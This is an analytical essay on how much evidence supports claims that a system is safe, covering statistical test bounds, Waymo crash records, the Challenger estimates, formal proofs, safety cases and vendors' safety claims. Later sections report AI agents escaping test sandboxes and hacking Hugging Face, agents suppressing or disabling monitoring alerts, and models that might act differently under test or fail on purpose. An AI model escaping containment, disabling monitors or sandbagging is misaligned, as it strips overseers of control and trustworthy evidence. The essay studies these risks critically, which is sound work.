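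These examples all use records that people rarely have in arguments about politics or religion. People with controversial opinions always face opponents who are equally intelligent and well informed. Elga argues that the equal weight view still allows them to keep many of these opinions, because they seldom have to count their opponents as peers. Two friends who disagree about a basic political question usually disagree about many related questions too. If one of them sets all of those aside, she has little basis for judging that the other is as reliable as she is.

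This reply lets both friends keep their opinions, but it means that the more things two people disagree about, the less either has to listen to the other. Members of opposed sects could use it to ignore each other completely. It also gives an undecided listener no reason to prefer either friend. Locke thought that people must test their convictions by something "extrinsical to the persuasions themselves", and the visitor can do that by asking each colleague how she knows. If the first read the timetable last month and the second heard this morning that a new one starts today, he has good reason to expect the last train at 11:20 and no longer needs to consider how certain either colleague is.

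## What it would take to support a claim that a system is certainly safe

A visitor whose colleague says that the last train certainly leaves at 11:40 knows what the colleague is claiming. A hospital buying a program that recommends drug doses knows less if the vendor says only that the program is "certainly safe". The hospital has to find out what the vendor means by that before asking how the vendor knows.

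### Completing the claim

The hospital needs to know which harms the claim covers. A program that never recommends an overdose may still recommend too little of a drug, or leak patients' records. The hospital also needs to know what use the vendor intends. Doses that are right for adults can kill small children, and a program whose advice a pharmacist checks is safer than one that controls a pump directly.

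The period matters because small risks add up. Suppose the program recommends a dangerous overdose once in 100,000 prescriptions and the hospital writes 500,000 prescriptions a year. The hospital should expect about five dangerous recommendations a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent.

The claim also needs a failure rate to define "safe" and a degree of confidence that the true rate is no higher to define "certainly". After years of use, a hospital could be almost certain that a program fails once in 100 times, and the program would still be dangerous. Another program might fail only once in a million times, even though nobody yet has good reason to believe that it does.

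A specific claim might be, with 95 per cent confidence, that version 3 of a prescribing program will recommend a dangerous overdose less than once in 100,000 prescriptions over the next year, when doctors use it for adults and a pharmacist checks each order. Evidence can count against that claim, but it is hard to say what would count against "certainly safe". If a child receives an overdose, the vendor can reply that the program was for adults, and if an adult does, that a pharmacist should have caught it. If the vendor instead means that no failure is possible in any use, a single failure would refute the claim, but no amount of testing could establish it.

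### What testing without failures supports

Suppose the vendor tries the program on *n* prescriptions and it makes no dangerous recommendation. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

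When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a vendor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below about 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, it needs 300,000 tests without a failure.

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A person's credence that the rate is below the bound need not be 0.95, because it also depends on the credences they started with. Someone who initially treated every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely would end up with a credence of almost exactly 0.95. Someone who knew that similar programs often fail should be less confident.

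Likelihood ratios show why testing cannot support "certainly" in its strongest sense. A program that fails once in 100 runs would almost never pass 1,000 tests in a row, so passing them favours a perfect program over that one by more than 20,000 to 1. But a program that fails once in a million runs would pass them 99.9 per cent of the time, so passing them favours the perfect program over this one by only 1.001 to 1.

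### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take six weeks.

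Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it probably passed 275 million early in July.

Waymo's record includes at least one death, though. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. This death counts even if Waymo's car was not to blame, because the figure for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If it remains the only one, the fleet needs a total of about 435 million miles, which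 it would reach in spring 2027 at its present pace. Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national figure includes rural roads and motorways that differ from the city streets in Waymo's record. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes.

Testing safety on more common harms takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches human drivers on reported injuries. Waymo's cars have injury crashes at a rate of 0.67 per million miles, against the company's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*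 (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and puts the rate of injury crashes 81 per cent below that of human drivers.

Waymo's figures for crashes that cause serious injury or death also show what the bound adds to a clean record. In three cities it counts no such crashes at all:

| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human drivers per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
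| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |

Although all three records look equally perfect, the Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are better than human drivers there, while the Atlanta record alone cannot rule out that the cars are worse in that city.

Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that companies could not gather enough miles before releasing their cars to the public, and Waymo's mileage does not refute it. Most of the miles supporting the cars' safety came after Waymo began carrying passengers, so they could not have justified the decision to begin. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would still take a fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 44 years at 50 million miles a quarter.

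### When the bound does not hold

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. If a vendor runs 300,000 tests by making 100 nearly identical copies of each of 3,000 cases, the bound is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100,000.

Conditions in use can also differ from those in the tests. Suppose the vendor tested its program only on adults, and 1 per cent of the hospital's patients are children. However many adults were tested, the program could still fail for every child, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so its record provides little evidence about driving in snow. In May 2026 it paused its service on freeways in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites. The findings of *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS comparison,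 apply only to the vehicles it covered.

Adversaries are a greater difficulty because they look for the rare cases that random testing misses. Suppose one request in a million makes a chatbot reveal private data. A vendor who tries 10,000 random requests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can make the chatbot fail every time.

Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the bound applies to the version the vendor tested and even a small change can introduce a new fault. Waymo assesses each software release before using it, and its total mileage combines the records of many versions. Those records are relevant to the latest version only to the extent that it behaves like the earlier ones.

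The bound fails completely if a system behaves well only during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A car with this software would pass whether or not it was clean on the road, so passing had a likelihood ratio of 1, and more tests of the same kind would have added no evidence. A language model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could cause the same problem, even if nobody designed it to.

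### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Nobody can run a billion tests of most systems, so a claim that the risk is one in a billion usually depends on a theoretical argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The probability that matters is then

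P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

In one example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

A reader may have reason to be more worried about what happens if the argument fails. If similar systems with no good argument for their safety have failed disastrously 1 time in 100, that figure is a natural one to use instead:

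(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/100,000

Almost all of this risk comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the vendor lowered its own figure to one in a trillion or declared a catastrophe impossible. Ord and colleagues note that when a report rules out a disaster, P(X given A) = 0, but the risk can still be real if the report is mistaken.

Some stated risks are much smaller than any plausible chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from its Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Suppose there was a one in a billion chance that his reasoning was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was. The chance of disaster would then be 10⁻¹⁸, which is tiny but at least 10²² times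 his figure.

Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They also examine a safety argument for an earlier collider, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a mistake, after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be around to observe it.

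Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can generally lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, but when the stated risk is close to zero, it has almost no room to fall. They say claims of safety can still be supported even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument can help a great deal. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about one in 100 million. The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used two such arguments. The first was that black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they did not, and could swallow the Earth quickly, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments that share an assumption help much less, because they could all fail if it is wrong.

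The weak point in the method is P(X given not-A), the probability of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed, because such a flaw does not show that anything is dangerous. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use for the collider. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can describe how that could destroy the world, and refusing to drop it seems just as likely to. So the formula applies most strongly when people already have a specific reason to fear a failure.

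### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

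The shuttle's record before the accident could hardly have shown whether the engineers or the managers were right about its failure rate. It had flown 24 times without a loss, which supports a failure rate below about 12 per cent. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent on the engineers' estimate and almost 100 per cent on the managers', so the safe flights favoured the managers by a ratio of only about 1.3. Losing the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

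Feynman cited other evidence, a range safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. He thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

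The safe flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. Officials said this left a safety factor of three, because a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a crack runs a third of the way through a beam under an ordinary load. The bridge was designed not to crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Counting each flight as a success because the shuttle came back ignored the erosion, which was useful evidence about whether the next shuttle would come back.

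*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this dispute with the one over the risks of advanced AI. It answers the objection that only the engineers had objective probabilities by arguing that the difference is one of degree, since they had no large trials of the shuttle either. That is fair, but the degree matters, because the safety officer could learn from thousands of rocket flights and a wholly new kind of system has no such history. A lack of records justifies wider estimates, but it does not support 1 in 100,000 any more than 1 in 100.

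### What a formal proof can make certain

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. For example, a vendor might prove that its program never recommends more than the maximum dose for the weight on a patient's record. No input that meets the proof's assumptions could then break the rule, whether it came up by chance or was chosen by an attacker. If a computer has checked each step of the proof, people can reasonably be almost certain of the result.

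However, the proof is about a mathematical description of the program. If a nurse weighs a patient in pounds and records 154, and the program reads that as kilograms, it may recommend more than twice the correct maximum dose. The theorem is still true, because the dose does not exceed the limit for the recorded weight. The rule may also be wrong, if the usual maximum is dangerous for patients with kidney disease.

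A binary search program had this kind of problem for years. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking in the middle of the part that remains. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a proof that a version of it was correct. Ord and colleagues mention that programmers later found a bug in the version in Java's standard libraries, which had gone unnoticed for nine years and appeared only with very large lists. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. Whole numbers in mathematics have no upper limit, but a standard Java integer has a maximum, and the sum could exceed it and become negative.

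Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: errors of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all calculation errors but may leave the other two kinds unchanged. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in the calculation and a 1 in 50 chance that the model does not fit the system, a perfect proof reduces the total chance of a flaw only from about 2.1 to 2 per cent.

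Some researchers want to build AI systems around proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of methods that share three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, as the makers of other safety-critical systems must. Their standard is evidence that justifies high confidence, which is weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

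Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model things like human bodies or societies in enough detail to prove that an AI system will not harm them. Supporters can reply that a model need not be exact, because it can allow for a range of possible behaviour, and engineers can have the system shut down when its observations fall outside that range. This reply works best for narrow tasks with good physical models, such as controlling a power grid. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because no one has a precise specification of a harmful conversation.

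Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI, which it set up under Dalrymple's direction. In 2025 and 2026 the approach was still a research programme. Existing tools can prove limited facts about neural networks, for example that small changes to an image will not change how a network classifies it. Such proofs fall far short of guaranteeing that a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI systems, will not cause serious harm.

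### How a safety case records doubt

A proof, a set of tests and a driving record each support part of a claim about safety. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says it relies on its safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough to release, and on its crash record as a check afterwards.

A good safety case starts with the completed claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. It also lists the reasons for doubt that remain. Safety engineers call these defeaters, as Huemer does when he writes about appearances. Part of the hospital's list might look like this:

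| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 rarely recommends a dangerous dose for adults | No dangerous doses in 300,000 tests | All the tests used records from one city | Pharmacists check every order |
| No dose exceeds the limit for the recorded weight | Machine-checked proof | Staff may record the wrong weight | Scales send weights directly to the program |
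| Updates do not add new errors | The vendor repeats its tests after each update | The tests may miss a new kind of error | None yet, so the hospital blocks updates |

The third column lists ways the argument could fail, which helps a reader estimate P(not-A). Small doubts add up here too. If the claim needs five steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is almost 10 per cent. The column also shows which doubts more evidence could remove and which the hospital would have to accept.

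AI developers and researchers have begun to adapt this method to frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the foundations of these safety cases, cites a template for an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. Such an argument tries to show that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. Researchers at Google DeepMind made one in 2025 about the danger that a model might secretly work against its developers. They tested whether models could reason about their own situation and evade oversight, and argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm in this way.

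That "almost" has to cover several doubts. The testers may not have got the best performance out of the model, or the tests may have been harder than the real tasks. Other people may later give the model better tools. A model might also fail on purpose, although this would be difficult for one that cannot reason about its own situation. A safety case can list these doubts and what would reopen the question, such as an update or a higher score on a later test.

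The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, which makes them likely to overlook doubts. Ord and colleagues recommend dividing the work between one team that tries to assess the risk objectively and another that tries to show that the system is dangerous. The teams criticise each other's work in repeated rounds. A reader can then see which objections the second team raised and which the first team could not answer.

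## How strong safety claims by developers and vendors have fared

Most buyers of AI products never see a safety case. A law firm or hospital usually has to rely on the vendor's advertisements and a salesperson's answers, and some vendors have used these to make claims that allow for no failures. Researchers and regulators have since checked a few of those claims.

### Legal research without hallucinations

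A language model hallucinates when it makes something up and presents it as fact. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. That year, several legal publishers advertised research tools as free of this fault. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote three of them. Casetext described its method as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said that it avoided them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. None of these claims includes the word "certainly", but "eliminating" hallucinations implies that none will occur.

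The vendors had reason to expect fewer hallucinations. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a library of real legal documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results. A model is less likely to invent a court decision when it has been given the relevant one. But the search can return the wrong decision, and even when it doesn't, the model can misinterpret what it is given.

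The researchers tested the tools on more than 200 legal questions. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not drop questions or change the scoring after seeing the results. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. A lawyer who asks ten unrelated questions has an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one hallucination at the lower rate and a 98 per cent chance at the higher rate.

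LexisNexis could defend its claim by reading it narrowly. It promised hallucination-free citations, which might mean only that every citation leads to a real document. A tool could meet that standard while citing a real case for the opposite of what the court decided. The test does not refute this narrower claim, but a lawyer who relied on the advertisement would probably have expected more.

Some of the questions were deliberately hard, including ones with false premises, so the error rate in everyday use may have been lower. A journal published the study in 2025, but the results describe the tools as they were in 2024, and the versions on sale now could be better or worse.

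Lawyers could not easily have discovered any of this for themselves. Magesh and Surani note that vendors' claims are hard to check because the products are closed. The advertisements did not help lawyers compare the tools either, because vendors made similar claims for tools with quite different error rates.

### An error rate for hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold hospitals a program that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure.

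The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. In a settlement that Paxton's office announced on 18 September 2024, Pieces agreed to be accurate about how well its products worked. It paid no money, denied any wrongdoing and still maintained that its error rate was correct.

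The case is weaker evidence than the legal study because Paxton did not publish an error rate of his own and no court decided who was right. But the claimed error rate is so low that there is reason to doubt it. By the 3/n bound, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support its figure with 95 per cent confidence. Checking each summary against the patient's records, at ten minutes each, would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer. The company could have used software to do the checking, but if the software missed half of the severe errors, the true rate would be twice the measured one.

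A hospital would also have to ask what the company counted as severe and whether the rate was per summary or per sentence. If each summary has 20 sentences, a rate of one error per 100,000 sentences means that about one summary in 5,000 contains an error.

### Newer cases

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado. The company sold a program meant to detect AI-written text and claimed it was 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said independent testing on general text had found it was 53 per cent accurate.

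The difference between 98 and 53 per cent accuracy matters a great deal to anyone the program accuses. If the program flags human writing and misses AI writing at the same rate, then at 98 per cent accuracy its verdict that an AI wrote a student's essay would have a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49. At 53 per cent the ratio is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.1, so a teacher who punished the student based on that verdict would be doing little better than tossing a coin.

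Other cases are still in the courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. OpenAI replied that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Until a court examines the evidence, the suits show only that officials think the safety claims were false.

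### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

These cases cannot show that strong claims about AI products usually fail. Suppose 1,000 vendors advertise an error rate and 990 are telling the truth. Regulators investigate complaints and catch eight of the other ten. Someone who read only about those eight cases would see every claim fail, although 99 per cent of the claims were true. The DNA exonerations have the same limitation when used as evidence about eyewitnesses.

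The legal study is less affected by this problem, because the researchers chose leading products rather than ones already in trouble. But it covered only a few tools from one industry. Estimating a failure rate would require testing a random sample of vendors' claims.

Some strong claims have held up. Waymo's own figures imply that its driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put the difference at 81 per cent. This agreement does not make it certain that the cars are safe, but Waymo did not need to claim certainty. It gave a rate, a comparison and the places where the cars drove, so other people could work out what evidence would count against its claim.

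### What frontier developers have said about risk

Companies that build frontier models have often described risk in grades. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's testing and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. The company rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's risk framework.

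The words "cannot rule out" were informative because OpenAI did not use them about every model. Their literal meaning conveys almost no information, since under Cromwell's rule nobody should rule out any claim about the world that could be true, and OpenAI could therefore say the same about any model it makes. On 1 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level.

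A claim that a risk is "low" is hard to test. If a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster caused one, Anthropic could still say that the risk had been low. If nothing went wrong, that result would fit a 1 in 10 chance nearly as well as a 1 in 1,000 chance. Readers therefore need to know what range of probabilities "low" covers, over what period and for which harms. A developer that used the word consistently for dozens of models would also build up, as weather forecasters do, a record that outsiders could check.

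Developers have also issued unusually severe warnings about their own technology. Four advocacy groups cited several in a lawsuit they filed in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. A Google DeepMind paper listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" among the possible results of AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

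Companies have mixed motives for warning that their products might kill people. These warnings look more credible than reassurances because a company seems to have little to gain from them, but a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's skill to customers. Anthropic's most striking recent warning, from the document it filed to sell shares to the public, is that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a document, so lawyers tend to put in every risk they can think of. The advocacy groups also chose the quotations to win a case, and would have had no reason to include calmer ones.

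Amodei's 25 per cent and Anthropic's "low" are about different things, so they need not conflict. Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, including models that nobody has built yet and companies he does not run, while the system card is about one kind of risk from one model. Quoting only one of the two can make Anthropic sound reckless or complacent.

If Anthropic is right that no group of insurers could cover the worst incidents, buyers cannot use insurance prices as evidence of how likely those incidents are.

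### Test systems that reached real organisations

Developers test models for dangerous abilities in sandboxes, closed computing environments supposed to keep a model away from the outside world. In 2026 several companies reported that models had escaped. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, had left a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have been.

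On 16 November California sued OpenAI over these events. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight in environments strong enough to hold them. This wording is the state's summary of OpenAI's assurances, so it does not show that OpenAI claimed to be certain. The state calls the assurances misleading and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

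OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal of it as careless. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

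A single escape refutes a claim that models cannot get out of a sandbox, whether or not a court finds that OpenAI misled anyone. Measuring how often they get out also requires the number of test runs. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that happened in a million runs, the rate is about 8 in 100,000. If it happened in 10,000 runs, the rate is about 8 in 1,000.

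OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, which may be more worrying than the number. NPR reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. So before July, a week without a reported escape was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed.

Likelihood ratios show how much weaker. Suppose a company's monitoring catches an escape with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. A week without an alarm then favours "no escape" over "an escape" by a ratio of

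1 / (1 − d)

The ratio is 20 if the monitoring catches 95 per cent of escapes, but only 1.25 if it catches 20 per cent. A team that believed its monitoring caught 95 per cent when it really caught 20 could become very confident in its sandbox after a few weeks without an alarm, even if nobody had lied. The shuttle managers made a similar mistake when they counted every safe return as a success.

The value of *d* can also fall as models improve. According to the Associated Press, California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research in which more capable models were harder to supervise. If so, a year without detected problems in older models supports less confidence in newer ones, even if the monitoring tools are the same.

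Asking several laboratories whether their sandboxes were secure would not have helped much. They use similar methods and hire from the same small group of specialists, so they are likely to share blind spots. If three laboratories are confident for the same mistaken reason, their agreement adds no more evidence than the confidence of one.

OpenAI's own language after the attack was more careful. It called the attack a "warning shot" and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), promised "more isolated" test environments and more spending on its ability to step in quickly. "More isolated" means more isolated than an environment that failed, so the promise commits OpenAI to very little unless the company says how it will measure the improvement.

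### Requiring grounds before the claim

A vendor's claim deserves more weight if it would have been hard to make without evidence. American advertising law tries to make unsupported claims difficult. Under a 1984 FTC policy, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The evidence required depends on factors such as the kind of claim, the harm if it is false, and the cost of checking it. An advertiser who mentions a level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", must have at least that much.

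This rule requires grounds for a claim, so even a true claim can break it. Suppose a vendor that has never tested its product advertises an error rate below 1 per cent, and later tests find a rate of 0.5 per cent. The vendor still broke the rule. A rule against false claims alone would not have penalised it for risking its customers' safety on a guess.

The FTC ordered Workado to have reliable evidence for any future claim about its detector's accuracy. First cases often end in such an order, with no fine, but a company that breaks the order can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. The commission can pursue only a small share of misleading advertisements, so many vendors may reasonably expect to escape attention. If the FTC's policy works, it is mainly because large companies fear the publicity and years of supervision that come with an order.

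It should be difficult to claim that something is "certainly safe" under this policy, because the phrase suggests the highest level of proof, which no amount of testing can supply. But a vendor can still defend the claim by saying that nobody was supposed to take it literally.

Puffery is the legal term for praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world, and the law generally allows it. "Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries" is a factual claim because someone could count the errors, and so is "hallucination-free" because one invented case would refute it. A slogan like "safety comes first" is much closer to puffery.

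Calling a product "certainly safe" could be a statement of fact or puffery, depending on the context. If a vendor says it about a named product in answer to a hospital's question about overdoses, the hospital can fairly treat it as a statement of fact. On a billboard that mentions no harm or use, it may be puffery. A vendor who leaves out those details may therefore have both a stronger-sounding claim and a better legal defence. A buyer looking for evidence should prefer a vendor who makes a more modest claim that can be proved wrong, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000".

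A company can be sued even over a vague safety slogan. Florida has sued the chat service Discord, which is not an AI vendor, for telling families that "safety is at the core of everything we do". According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), the state contrasts the slogan with Discord's practices, alleging that it let adults pose as minors with only an email address and a self-reported birthday, and let strangers message children by default. Discord could argue that the slogan describes its values. Florida's better argument is that parents would take it to mean that the company had at least taken obvious safety precautions.

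### Laws about catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
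|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned, with a good-faith exception |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

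The California and Illinois laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under both laws, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Neither law covers a false claim about a prescribing program that harms patients one at a time.

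California bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with yearly revenues above $500 million can be fined under the law, so a smaller developer that lied about its model's dangers would not face such a fine.

The good-faith exception roughly matches the distinction between feeling certain and having grounds. A statement is exempt from the ban only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Sincere conviction meets only the first requirement. An executive who sincerely told the public that a model could not escape would still need to show that someone with the company's information could reasonably have said so. The exception also rightly protects a developer that had good evidence and turned out to be wrong, since otherwise a company would risk a penalty for every honest forecast.

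The $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Suppose a misleading assurance is worth $5 million in sales. A company that cares only about money would give it even if it was sure to pay a $1 million penalty, but would risk a $10 million penalty only if the chance of having to pay was below 50 per cent.

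This overstates the weakness of the law, because the state could count each statement as a separate violation, and a company found to have lied about catastrophic risk would lose customers and staff. The state also doesn't have to rely on SB 53. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and is asking the court to make the company change its practices and give up profits.

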